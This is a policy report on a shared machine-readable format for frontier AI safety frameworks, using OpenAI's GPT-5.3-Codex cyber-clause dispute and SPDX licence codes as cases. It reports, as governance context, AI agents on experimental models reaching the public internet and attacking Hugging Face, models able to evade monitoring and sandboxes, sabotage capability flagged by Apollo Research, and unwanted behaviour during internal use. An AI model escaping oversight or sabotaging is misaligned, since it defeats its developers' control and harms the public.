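# A shared structured vocabulary for AI developers' safety commitments

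## What AI developers promise, and what a shared format would add

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will assess its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do when it finds one. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on models that act autonomously. A minority also cover other harms, such as child sexual exploitation.

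Developers write these documents in ordinary prose, each with its own terms, thresholds and exceptions, so readers have to work out from the wording how two companies' promises differ. One remedy would be for every developer to state its promises in the same labelled fields, in a format that software can read. That might make the promises easier to compare, track and enforce, or companies might learn to fill in the fields without changing anything else they do.

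### The frameworks now in force

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company framework followed that September (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen organizations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which four more later joined.

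The Seoul text, which is reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories undertake to assess risks before they deploy a model, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduce it, and to explain how they will stay below those thresholds. If they cannot stay below them, they promise not to develop or deploy the model. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. It may define them by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. A common format would have to handle this variety, which the commitments have allowed from the start.

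People often say there are twelve frameworks, a figure that dates from 2025. In November of that year, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one. The count was still twelve in September 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of every framework and found the same twelve developers as METR: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

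Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI all issued new versions of their frameworks in 2026, so quotations in surveys from 2025 are out of date for six of the twelve developers. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July. OpenAI's main framework dates from April 2025, Magic's from July 2024, and the other four developers' from February 2025.

Several prominent developers have not published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai (Zhipu's new name) and urged Mistral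 to publish a full one.

The count also depends on what one accepts as a framework. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, issued a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 in July 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists it in its references, but it is not among Zhu's twelve frameworks. Some developers now have more than one document. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Zhu treats both as companions to the main texts.

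### If-then commitments

The central promise in most frameworks is an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if the protections are not ready. In one of his examples, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from it. Karnofsky thinks the form can appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, because the developer must add protections soon if the capabilities arrive soon, but need do little beyond testing if they never arrive.

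The trigger is the condition in the "if" half, and the threshold is the level of capability or risk that meets it. Developers check for it with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. These tests are necessarily indirect. As Karnofsky points out, the decisive experiment would have novices produce and release a real weapon, so evaluators use easier substitutes, most often questions about chemistry and biology. Some developers allow for this indirectness by acting when a model nears a threshold, before it has clearly crossed it.

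The "then" half consists of safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run the model and undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Other safeguards govern how the developer releases the model, for instance by monitoring what users ask of it.

When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied. The system card covers one model at one moment, while the framework is a standing promise about all future models. System cards contain much of the public evidence on whether the developer kept that promise.

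Frameworks contain more than if-then commitments. Zhu traced 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and 41 in OpenAI's first framework. Many of the commitments in the collection concern governance or disclosure, such as how often a company will review the document.

### Similar promises, different names

OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, for example, have each made a version of the promise to apply safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. The table paraphrases the texts that were current in September 2026. METR quotes OpenAI's and Amazon's, and Zhu quotes Meta's, which dates from April 2026.

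| Developer | Name of the level | What the level means | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI | Critical | The model may open a new way of causing severe harm, with no ready precedent | Safeguards during development too, whatever the release plans |
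| Meta | High | Tests before safeguards suggest that the model has crossed the high risk threshold | No external release without strong evidence that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | The model could cause severe public safety risks | "Appropriate safeguards" |

OpenAI uses "High" for a level of capability, while Meta uses it for a level of risk. "Critical" is OpenAI's upper level, but Amazon uses it for the point at which safeguards begin, so a reader who matched the two documents by label could easily pair the wrong levels. The promises also differ in firmness, since OpenAI and Meta make release conditional on a result, whereas Amazon's sentence lets the company decide what is appropriate. This comparison is not quite fair to Amazon, because METR counts it among nine developers with conditions for halting a release, but readers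 have to look elsewhere in Amazon's text to find that firmer promise.

Developers also define the same danger differently. For biological weapons, OpenAI's High level covers helping novices make known threats, and its Critical level includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new one. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework has not changed since February 2025, puts both under one threshold. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while G42 refers to a person with "only introductory biology experience". These may describe the same person, but the definitions are not precise enough to tell. OpenAI also measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, while G42's definition, as METR quotes it, names no baseline.

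### What a format could standardize

A shared vocabulary is an agreed list of terms, each with one definition. If developers had one, "novice" would mean the same thing in OpenAI's framework and in G42's. A schema specifies which fields an entry has and which values each field may take. An identifier is a short fixed code that stands for one term, text or commitment, so that people and programs can refer to it without quoting it. A text is machine-readable, as the term is used here, if software can find and compare its parts without interpreting prose, which is not the case for a framework in PDF.

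Language models can interpret prose, so the distinction is less sharp than it was a few years ago. Zhu used Claude models to help trace and code 710 commitments across versions of the frameworks. Three independent runs agreed at 0.92 to 0.94 on whether a change was material, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement fell to between 0.76 and 0.80 on whether the developer had announced the change fully, partly or not at all. No second human checked the coding. Software can already do much of the reading, so a format would mainly prevent arguments over what a sentence means, provided the developer has settled that before filling in the field.

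A standard could specify a framework's layout, its terms or the content of its promises, and it could specify any one of these without the others.

Efforts to standardize safety frameworks have gone furthest on layout. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists five parts that a framework should have: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. The Forum describes the list as a preliminary consensus among its member firms. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a fuller template, with sample language and blank sections, drawn mainly from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both documents are prose, so two developers could adopt the same headings and still mean different things by "critical".

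The closest work on terms supports compliance with the EU's AI Act. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) covers AIRO and VAIR, vocabularies for describing the risks of AI systems in a form that software can process, and ways to combine them with DPV, a similar vocabulary for privacy. A developer could perhaps borrow terms from these vocabularies, but they do not list the capability thresholds and safeguards that frameworks contain.

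Proposals about content concern what a developer must promise, whatever words it uses. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that developers maintain frameworks that meet federal standards and submit to audits by accredited verifiers. California already requires large developers to publish a framework, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state still has to decide how detailed these frameworks should be. A rule on detail would affect content but could leave each company's terminology unchanged.

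As of early December 2026, there appears to be no common machine-readable format for safety frameworks, either in use or as a published proposal. The nearest thing is a format for compliance evidence, described in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026). The paper adapts OSCAL, a language from the US standards agency NIST that cloud providers use to document their security for the federal government. It adds sixteen fields for AI and applies them to a medical imaging system and a credit-scoring model.

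In the credit example, each rule names a measure, a comparison, a threshold and a consequence. One rule requires the ratio between women's and men's rates of favorable outcomes to exceed 0.80, and another requires the ratio between age groups' rates to exceed 0.50. The ratio in the data is 0.818 for sex, which passes, and 0.286 for age, which fails. If the failed rule's consequence field reads "block", the software stops the training run. No one has to interpret the rules, because every part is a number or an item from a list.

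Few promises in safety frameworks look like that. OpenAI's High level for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. Software could record that phrase and what follows from it, but could not tell whether a model had met the standard. Developers have not always kept the numbers they did set. Until June 2026, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK; its current framework replaces this with a qualitative criterion.

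### The case for a format, and the worry about it

The case for a shared format is that it would make commitments easier to compare, track and enforce. Easier comparison is the most obvious benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks vary in their risk tiers, in how often developers test, and in whether a developer would delete a model's weights or only pause its development. With common fields, a reader could look up any of these points for all twelve developers at once.

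Tracking means following one promise over time, through revisions of the framework and into the system cards that should show whether the developer kept it. This is hard now, partly because the documents are long. Vague commitments also make it difficult to tell whether companies have honored them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the same twelve developers. If each promise had its own identifier, a missing or altered one would at least be easy to spot. As for enforcement, California's law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a regulator or auditor checking compliance needs to know exactly what the developer promised and when the promise applies.

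A shared format could become a box-ticking exercise, in which a developer completes every field but behaves as before, or picks the vaguest value the schema allows. A developer could also make fewer promises, since each would be easy to count and to hold against it. Websites that coded their privacy policies in an earlier format, P3P, often posted false or empty entries. *Silent Revision* itself recommends a legal duty to list every material change to a framework, but Zhu sees a similar danger there, because a company could publish a marked-up copy that shows every edit without flagging the ones that matter.

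## The parts of a single commitment

A commitment record states one commitment in labelled fields instead of prose. It needs about ten fields: the party making the promise, the models it covers, the trigger, the required action, the deadline, the strength of the duty, the exceptions, the evidence, the person who decides, and the rules for changing the text. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good document to test these fields on. It contains most of this information, though rarely in one place, and one of its clauses led to a public dispute in February 2026 over what the company had promised.

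### Ten fields

The party field needs a legal name. OpenAI writes "we" throughout its framework, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a November 2026 lawsuit, names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. A record without a legal name would leave open which of them owes the duty and whether a subsidiary or a buyer would take it over.

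OpenAI's framework covers any deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier report has addressed the risks. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release, some agents that only its own staff use, and older models whose conditions of use change, for instance when customers are first allowed to fine-tune them. Without a field for the models covered, a developer could keep its promise for its flagship model and release a modified copy that the promise doesn't cover.

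A commitment in if-then form has a trigger and a required action, and a record needs both. Both can be hard to fill in. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, but whether a model has actually met the trigger is a matter of "holistic judgment", informed by advice from a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. A record that gave only the test score would therefore misstate the trigger. The required action is to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which specifies a result rather than particular measures. OpenAI lists possible measures in an appendix but warns that the list is not a definitive checklist.

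Deadlines in safety frameworks are usually events rather than dates. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse "before external deployment" in its entry on biological and chemical weapons, but requires the same safeguards "for external deployment" in its entry on cybersecurity. The second wording sets no deadline that OpenAI could miss. The difference is probably accidental, since OpenAI writes elsewhere that safeguards come before deployment, but anyone filling in a deadline field would have noticed it.

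Strength is how firmly the developer commits itself. The verb usually shows this, with "will" and "require" being firm and "may" and "expect" being weak. OpenAI's table of safeguards mixes firm and weak wording, because most of its entries begin with "Require" but appear in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If the record omits strength, readers can't tell a firm duty from an aspiration, and a developer with more aspirations looks more committed than it is.

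An exception can appear many pages away from the promise it qualifies. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The table of safeguards doesn't mention this exception, so a record copied only from the table would make the promise look stronger than it is.

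The evidence field records what would show that the developer kept its promise. Without it, outsiders have no agreed document to ask for. OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections, and the public receives a version that the company may redact or summarize. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. "Structured" here describes the argument, and the documents could still be ordinary prose.

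OpenAI is clear about who decides. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. A record without a field for the decision-maker would not show that the person who judges whether the safeguards suffice also runs the business that wants to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group also settles doubts about whether the framework covers a particular model, but OpenAI doesn't say who settles doubts about what a clause means.

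Changes to the text go through the same people. OpenAI promises to review the text at least once a year but sets no notice period for changes. If a record omits the rules for changes, a reader cannot tell whether the developer may rewrite a promise on the day it falls due.

### One clause, two records

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level at which a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's framework lists four responses to that level. The third begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", refers to Appendix C.2 for examples, and ends "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and internal deployment means that OpenAI's own staff use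 the model on the company's systems.

The neighboring column, which describes the risk, does contain one. OpenAI writes there that some models could get around its technical controls, such as monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model), and so undermine its handling of every other risk. The sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. The phrase could be a second condition on the duty, or only an explanation of why the safeguards matter.

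| Field | If High cyber capability is enough | If the model must also be autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Party | OpenAI | Same |
| Models | Covered models in large-scale internal use | Same |
| Trigger | Cyber capability is High | Cyber capability is High AND long-range autonomy is present |
| Required action | Safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard | Same |
| Deadline | Before large-scale internal deployment | Same |
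| Strength | Required | Same |
| Exceptions | Another developer has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards | Same |
| Evidence | Safeguards Report | Same |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Same |
| Changes | OpenAI's leadership, after review by the same group | Same |

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's frontier AI law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. It also reports OpenAI's response that it was confident in its compliance and that the group had misread the framework. A note in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) had already said that the company had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. According to the note, the safeguards were meant to be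 necessary only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and future versions of the framework would make this explicit.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This is partly a dispute about the field for changes. The note altered the promise at the moment it applied if High cyber capability alone was enough to trigger it, but only explained the promise if the model also had to be autonomous. A record would have to specify whether explanatory notes count as changes, and whether they can apply to a model already released.

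The wording favors the Midas Project, though less clearly than Calvin suggests. The column that lists OpenAI's duties does not mention autonomy. But the only danger in that row that concerns misaligned models is the one OpenAI describes in conjunction with autonomy, so the company's reading at least fits the purpose of the clause. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any of the main risk areas, but it does not make clear whether the model must also be autonomous.

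At least one outside reader was unsure about the clause long before the dispute. In April 2025, Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cyber capability. It did not mention autonomy, but it qualified the claim with "probably".

### The model's results, and the case of an unknown

OpenAI based GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber rating on three kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, where a model has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden string of text, it did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for its predecessor. The largest gain came in simulated attacks on whole networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), compared with 53% for its predecessor. No earlier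 OpenAI model had passed the company's thresholds on all three.

OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Irregular, an outside security lab, tested the model on a further set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI still treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

There was no comparable test for autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these substitutes and that internal experts agreed. But the system card contains some signs of autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model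 make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

| Cyber capability | Long-range autonomy | Safeguards due if High cyber capability is enough? | Safeguards due if the model must also be autonomous? |
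|---|---|---|---|
| High | Present | Yes | Yes |
| High | Absent | Yes | No |
| High | Inconclusive | Yes | Not settled |

OpenAI's public position was that autonomy was absent, but its own description of its tests fits "inconclusive" better. If the result was inconclusive, the two-condition record gives no answer, because in three-valued logic "true and unknown" is unknown. The record therefore needs a default, a rule for what to do when a test does not settle the matter. If the record has no default, software will often supply one. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, returns only the rows for which a condition is true, so in practice an unknown counts as a no.

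If an unknown counts as present, the safeguards are required for GPT-5.3-Codex under both records. But a developer would then have to apply them to every High model until someone devises a good test. If an unknown counts as absent, the developer avoids that requirement but is better off with no test than with a good one.

OpenAI applied the cautious default to cyber capability and, in effect, the lenient one to autonomy. It could defend the difference because the model had passed three cyber tests with set thresholds, while no autonomy result was nearly as clear. But there was no autonomy threshold for the model to cross. OpenAI files long-range autonomy under "Research Categories", its label for capabilities that it does not yet track as closely as cyber capability, in some cases because nobody can yet measure them rigorously.

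For promises about severe harm, the cautious default seems better. Karnofsky points out in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment that a model which appears to lack a capability in testing may show it once someone prompts it differently, fine-tunes it or gives it more tools. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that, during limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. Although that was a different model, and the tests concerned its behavior, not its level of autonomy, the incident is a reason to give less weight to a clean result on a substitute test.

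The two readings are also closer than the dispute suggests. Appendix C.2, which the disputed clause cites, lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model, including that the model cannot act autonomously. So even if High cyber capability alone triggers the duty, OpenAI could perhaps have met it by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the necessary autonomy. The readings differ in who bears the burden of proof. If autonomy is part of the trigger, OpenAI has no duty until someone shows that the model has it. Otherwise, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks it. Apart from the need to write a report, this difference matters little when the test for autonomy is conclusive, but when the test is inconclusive, it determines whether OpenAI met its commitment.

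Showing that the model lacked a capability would have been difficult in February. Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, cautioned that the model's growing skill at sabotage may weaken safety arguments that rest on what a model cannot do. OpenAI could not have relied on oversight instead, because its monitoring of internal use reviewed the model's work only after the fact, and the company wrote that this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. So if High cyber capability was enough to trigger the duty, OpenAI had probably not met it. It remains unclear whether OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale", which the framework does not define.

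No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the clause. In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project made further allegations in September, over a later OpenAI framework with risk tiers. The state sued in November over other events, after agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own policies, but the suit rests on unfair-competition and nuisance law, so it may never settle what the February clause meant.

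The promised clarification has been slow to arrive. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but the April 2025 version was still in force in September.

### What existing schemas can express

Schemas for deployed AI systems already cover several of the ten fields. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that accompanies an AI agent and sets out what the agent may do. Each rule names a subject, an action, the thing acted on, a condition and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. In an example for a bank, the agent may make a payment on its own only if the risk score is below 0.70, the amount is at most 2,000, the payee is not new and several other conditions hold. At a risk score of 0.70 or more, a person must approve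 the payment.

Policy Cards separate obligations from these permissions. An obligation is something the system must always do in stated circumstances, such as recording a customer's consent, and each is tied to log entries that an auditor can check. Exceptions require a named approver, a justification and an expiry date. In an example for a medical assistant that sorts patients by urgency, a remote clinic may override a rule for 12 hours if two people approve.

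The medical example also has a default for unknowns. If a patient's vital signs are missing, or the system's confidence is below 0.8, the case goes to a clinician. A developer could similarly send an inconclusive autonomy test to a named person who must decide by a fixed date and publish the reasons. This would be less strict than counting every unknown capability as present, but it would still prevent the developer from treating an inconclusive result as a pass by default.

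The Policy Card format would fit company promises poorly in several ways. A card governs one system in one setting, whereas a safety framework binds an organization for years and covers models that do not exist yet. A card's conditions are mostly values that software can read when the system acts, but a framework depends on human judgments about capability. The cards have no field for how strongly a commitment binds, since every rule in them is meant to be binding. Their section on changes deals with approval inside the organization, and a public promise also needs some way to notify outsiders.

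A Policy Card would not have prevented the February dispute by itself either. Its schema defines a condition as a string of text, and the program that checks a card for errors looks for problems such as missing sections or dates that are out of order. OpenAI's ambiguous sentence could have passed that check. To catch the ambiguity, the schema would have to make the author enter each condition separately and state how the conditions combine.

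A more recent format from IBM is further from company promises. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes files that list what a model's reply may and may not contain, how the model should decline a request, and which "exception" to record. This exception is a code that signals a violation, whereas in Policy Cards an exception is a permitted, temporary departure from a rule, so a developer who borrowed from both would have to rename one of them. IBM's experience supports including a field for changes, because an audit of its model development under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, required the company to track versions.

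### Promises that encode easily, and promises that do not

Some promises would go into a record almost unchanged. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That sentence supplies the party, the models, the required action and the length of the wait. The record would also need the event that starts the 14 days and a definition of capabilities research, since safety work can also make a model more capable. The words "as an experiment" belong in the field for changes because they suggest that Anthropic may stop.

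A commitment can be easy to encode but hard to verify. Outsiders cannot see when Anthropic's researchers first use a model, so the evidence field would have to name something like dated access logs that an auditor could inspect. Recording the period as 14 days also doesn't show whether two weeks is long enough to make a difference.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in the same month, is much harder to encode. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines and no common risk limits. The trigger field would contain the words "where appropriate", the deadline field would be blank, and the decision would presumably fall to each signatory. "Where appropriate" is discretionary wording, which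 leaves the developer to decide whether to act.

OpenAI, which signed the Paris Call, is slightly more specific in its own framework. It promises to work with outside evaluators if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. A record of this clause would fill every important field, yet OpenAI could comply indefinitely without commissioning a test. A schema can't make the promise firm, but it could require the developer to mark the duty as discretionary, so that a count of companies promising outside testing would not group it with unconditional promises.

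A schema can expose ambiguities like the one in OpenAI's cybersecurity clause. Whoever filled in the trigger field in April 2025 would have had to enter either one condition or two and, if two, choose a default for an inconclusive test. A schema would also make missing deadlines and unnamed decision-makers easier to spot, because a blank field is more noticeable than an omission in prose.

Other phrases, such as "sufficiently minimize", "large-scale" and "reasonably hardened targets" (from OpenAI's definition of High cyber capability), would fit easily into their fields, but any argument about them would then be about how to define them. The same applies to the correction that OpenAI has promised. Adding autonomy to the trigger would make the logic of the clause clear, but the result for any given model would then depend on what counts as long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no threshold for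 that in February.

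## Common terms and identifiers, and the example of software licences

Two commitment records can be compared only if both developers fill in the fields from the same list of terms. Programmers had a similar problem with software licences, the texts that set out what others may do with code. Hundreds of licences exist, some differing by a single clause, and people often referred to them loosely. "A BSD-style license", for example, can mean several texts with different requirements. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), a project of the Linux Foundation, gives each common licence a short code and publishes rules for using it.

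### The list and the matching rules

For each license, the SPDX License List gives an identifier, a full name, the complete text and a permanent web address. spdx_expression's *SPDX License List Data*, which documents a program that reads these identifiers, counts 727 licenses and 84 exceptions in the February 2026 version. Exceptions are texts that modify a license and cannot stand alone. SPDX asks people to stop using 32 deprecated license identifiers, most of which have better replacements, but keeps them valid so that old files remain readable.

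An identifier is only useful if everyone attaches it to the same text, so the specification from SPDX (2024) includes matching rules. The words must be the same and in the same order, with no added clauses. Differences in spacing, capital letters, bullet style, copyright notices and variant spellings are ignored. Differences in punctuation usually prevent a match, because they can change the meaning. Some licenses also contain text that can be replaced without affecting the match, such as the copyright holder's name in the third clause of the BSD license.

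SPDX marks the replaceable and optional passages in a file for each license, so that software can apply its rules for matching license texts. SPDX reports that tools had previously matched texts inconsistently, and that the number of marks rose from 85 to over 6,400 when the project moved to a new file format. The rules do not settle what a license means, so two people who both write "BSD-3-Clause" to refer to the same text may still disagree about what it requires.

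### Decoding an expression

Many files fall under more than one license, so SPDX has a small grammar for combining codes. OR offers a choice, AND means that both licenses apply, WITH attaches an exception, and a plus sign allows any later version of the license. The licensing rules of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, include this example:

`(GPL-2.0 WITH Linux-syscall-note) OR MIT`

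1. `GPL-2.0` is version 2 of the GNU General Public License. Anyone may change the code, but those who distribute a changed version must release its source code under the same license.
2. `WITH Linux-syscall-note` attaches an exception. Ordinary programs communicate with the kernel through a fixed interface, and the note makes clear that the license's requirements do not extend to them.
3. The parentheses group the license with its exception.
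4. `OR MIT` lets the recipient choose the MIT license instead, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice and the license text.

A company could therefore take this file under the MIT license and use it in a product whose source code it keeps secret. If the expression used AND instead of OR, as another of the kernel's examples does, the company would have to comply with both licenses.

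The parentheses are optional here, because SPDX applies WITH before AND, and AND before OR. They are needed in `MIT AND (LGPL-2.1-or-later OR BSD-3-Clause)`, where the recipient must always comply with the MIT license. Without the parentheses, the recipient could choose BSD-3-Clause alone.

When programmers write "MPL/MIT", readers have to guess whether the slash means "and" or "or". The SPDX grammar requires programmers to specify which they mean. OpenAI's cybersecurity clause was ambiguous and needed to be made explicit in the same way.

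For a license that is not on the list, the author makes up a code that begins with `LicenseRef-` and supplies the license's text. A later draft of SPDX's grammar also allows NONE, which means that there is no license, and NOASSERTION, which means that the person filling in the field makes no claim either way. A commitment record could use the same distinction to separate a promise without a deadline from one whose deadline the reader could not work out.

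### Adoption and upkeep

The kernel's rules require an identifier in every source file, on the first line that can hold a comment. Developers used to paste a standard notice there, but typos and formatting made the notices hard for software to check. The kernel's source code also includes a file for each exception, which lists the licences the exception may modify.

Projects have adopted the identifiers gradually and with little effort, since an identifier takes one line and a project can start with its new files. The code-hosting site GitHub uses the identifiers, and an earlier version of the SPDX specification became an international standard in 2021. When Fedora, a version of Linux, adopted the identifiers, its packagers found many licenses that were missing from the SPDX list. According to Fedora's announcement, this work accounted for the vast majority of the 40 licenses that SPDX added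 in one release.

Even a well-run list can contain an ambiguous code. The kernel's rules use plain `GPL-2.0`, but SPDX's *Handling License Info* now tells authors to write `GPL-2.0-only` or `GPL-2.0-or-later` to make clear whether later versions are allowed.

A legal team of lawyers, engineers and project managers decides what goes on the list. Anyone can join, and SPDX's *Legal Team* page lists two calls a month. The team applies published criteria, including whether significant projects use the licence and whether its text is "understandable and stable". SPDX describes the people who review submissions as "a small number of volunteers".

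### Missing and misleading labels

Many people who could label their work do not. In software registries, where the practice is well established, researchers have found incomplete licensing in 7.3% of packages on NPM (for JavaScript) and 14.9% on Maven (for Java). Licence information is missing far more often for AI models and datasets. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an analysis by Stalnaker and colleagues, which found that only 37.8% of models and 27.6% of datasets on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, had a declared machine-readable licence.

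Works that carry a licence label often lack the licence text or a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced datasets on Hugging Face to the models trained on them, and those models to applications on GitHub. It selected 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all carried one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause), then used a scanner to look for the licence text and a copyright notice. These licences require anyone who passes the work on to include both.

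The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models had both the text and the notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. The labels were the same on GitHub and Hugging Face, so the format can't explain the gap. Programmers on GitHub have long kept a licence file with their code and have tools that read it. Hugging Face displays the licence from a line of metadata, which a publisher can fill in without adding the text.

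Licence labels can also be wrong about the terms of upstream datasets and models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% included at least one component with no declared licence. In one example, 1,656 applications use a model labelled Apache-2.0. Of the 21 training datasets that model lists, nine have no declared licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms. Where the dataset, model and application all had known licences, permissive terms were kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but each category of more demanding terms was kept less than 7% of the time.

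The study covers only popular models whose publishers name their training data, which is the case for just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. It also counts vague entries such as "other" as undeclared, which may overstate the problem. Even so, sampling alone can't easily explain the difference in survival rates. Publishers seem to choose the label that causes the least trouble, and nobody checks it against the source.

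Coded terms make such checks possible. In an earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5% of transitions from model to application dropped restrictive licence clauses. They then encoded almost 200 licence clauses as rules, and their prototype could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. A similar program for safety frameworks might flag a system card that reports a High rating without the safeguards the framework requires for that rating, though it could not determine whether the rating was correct.

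### What carries over to safety commitments

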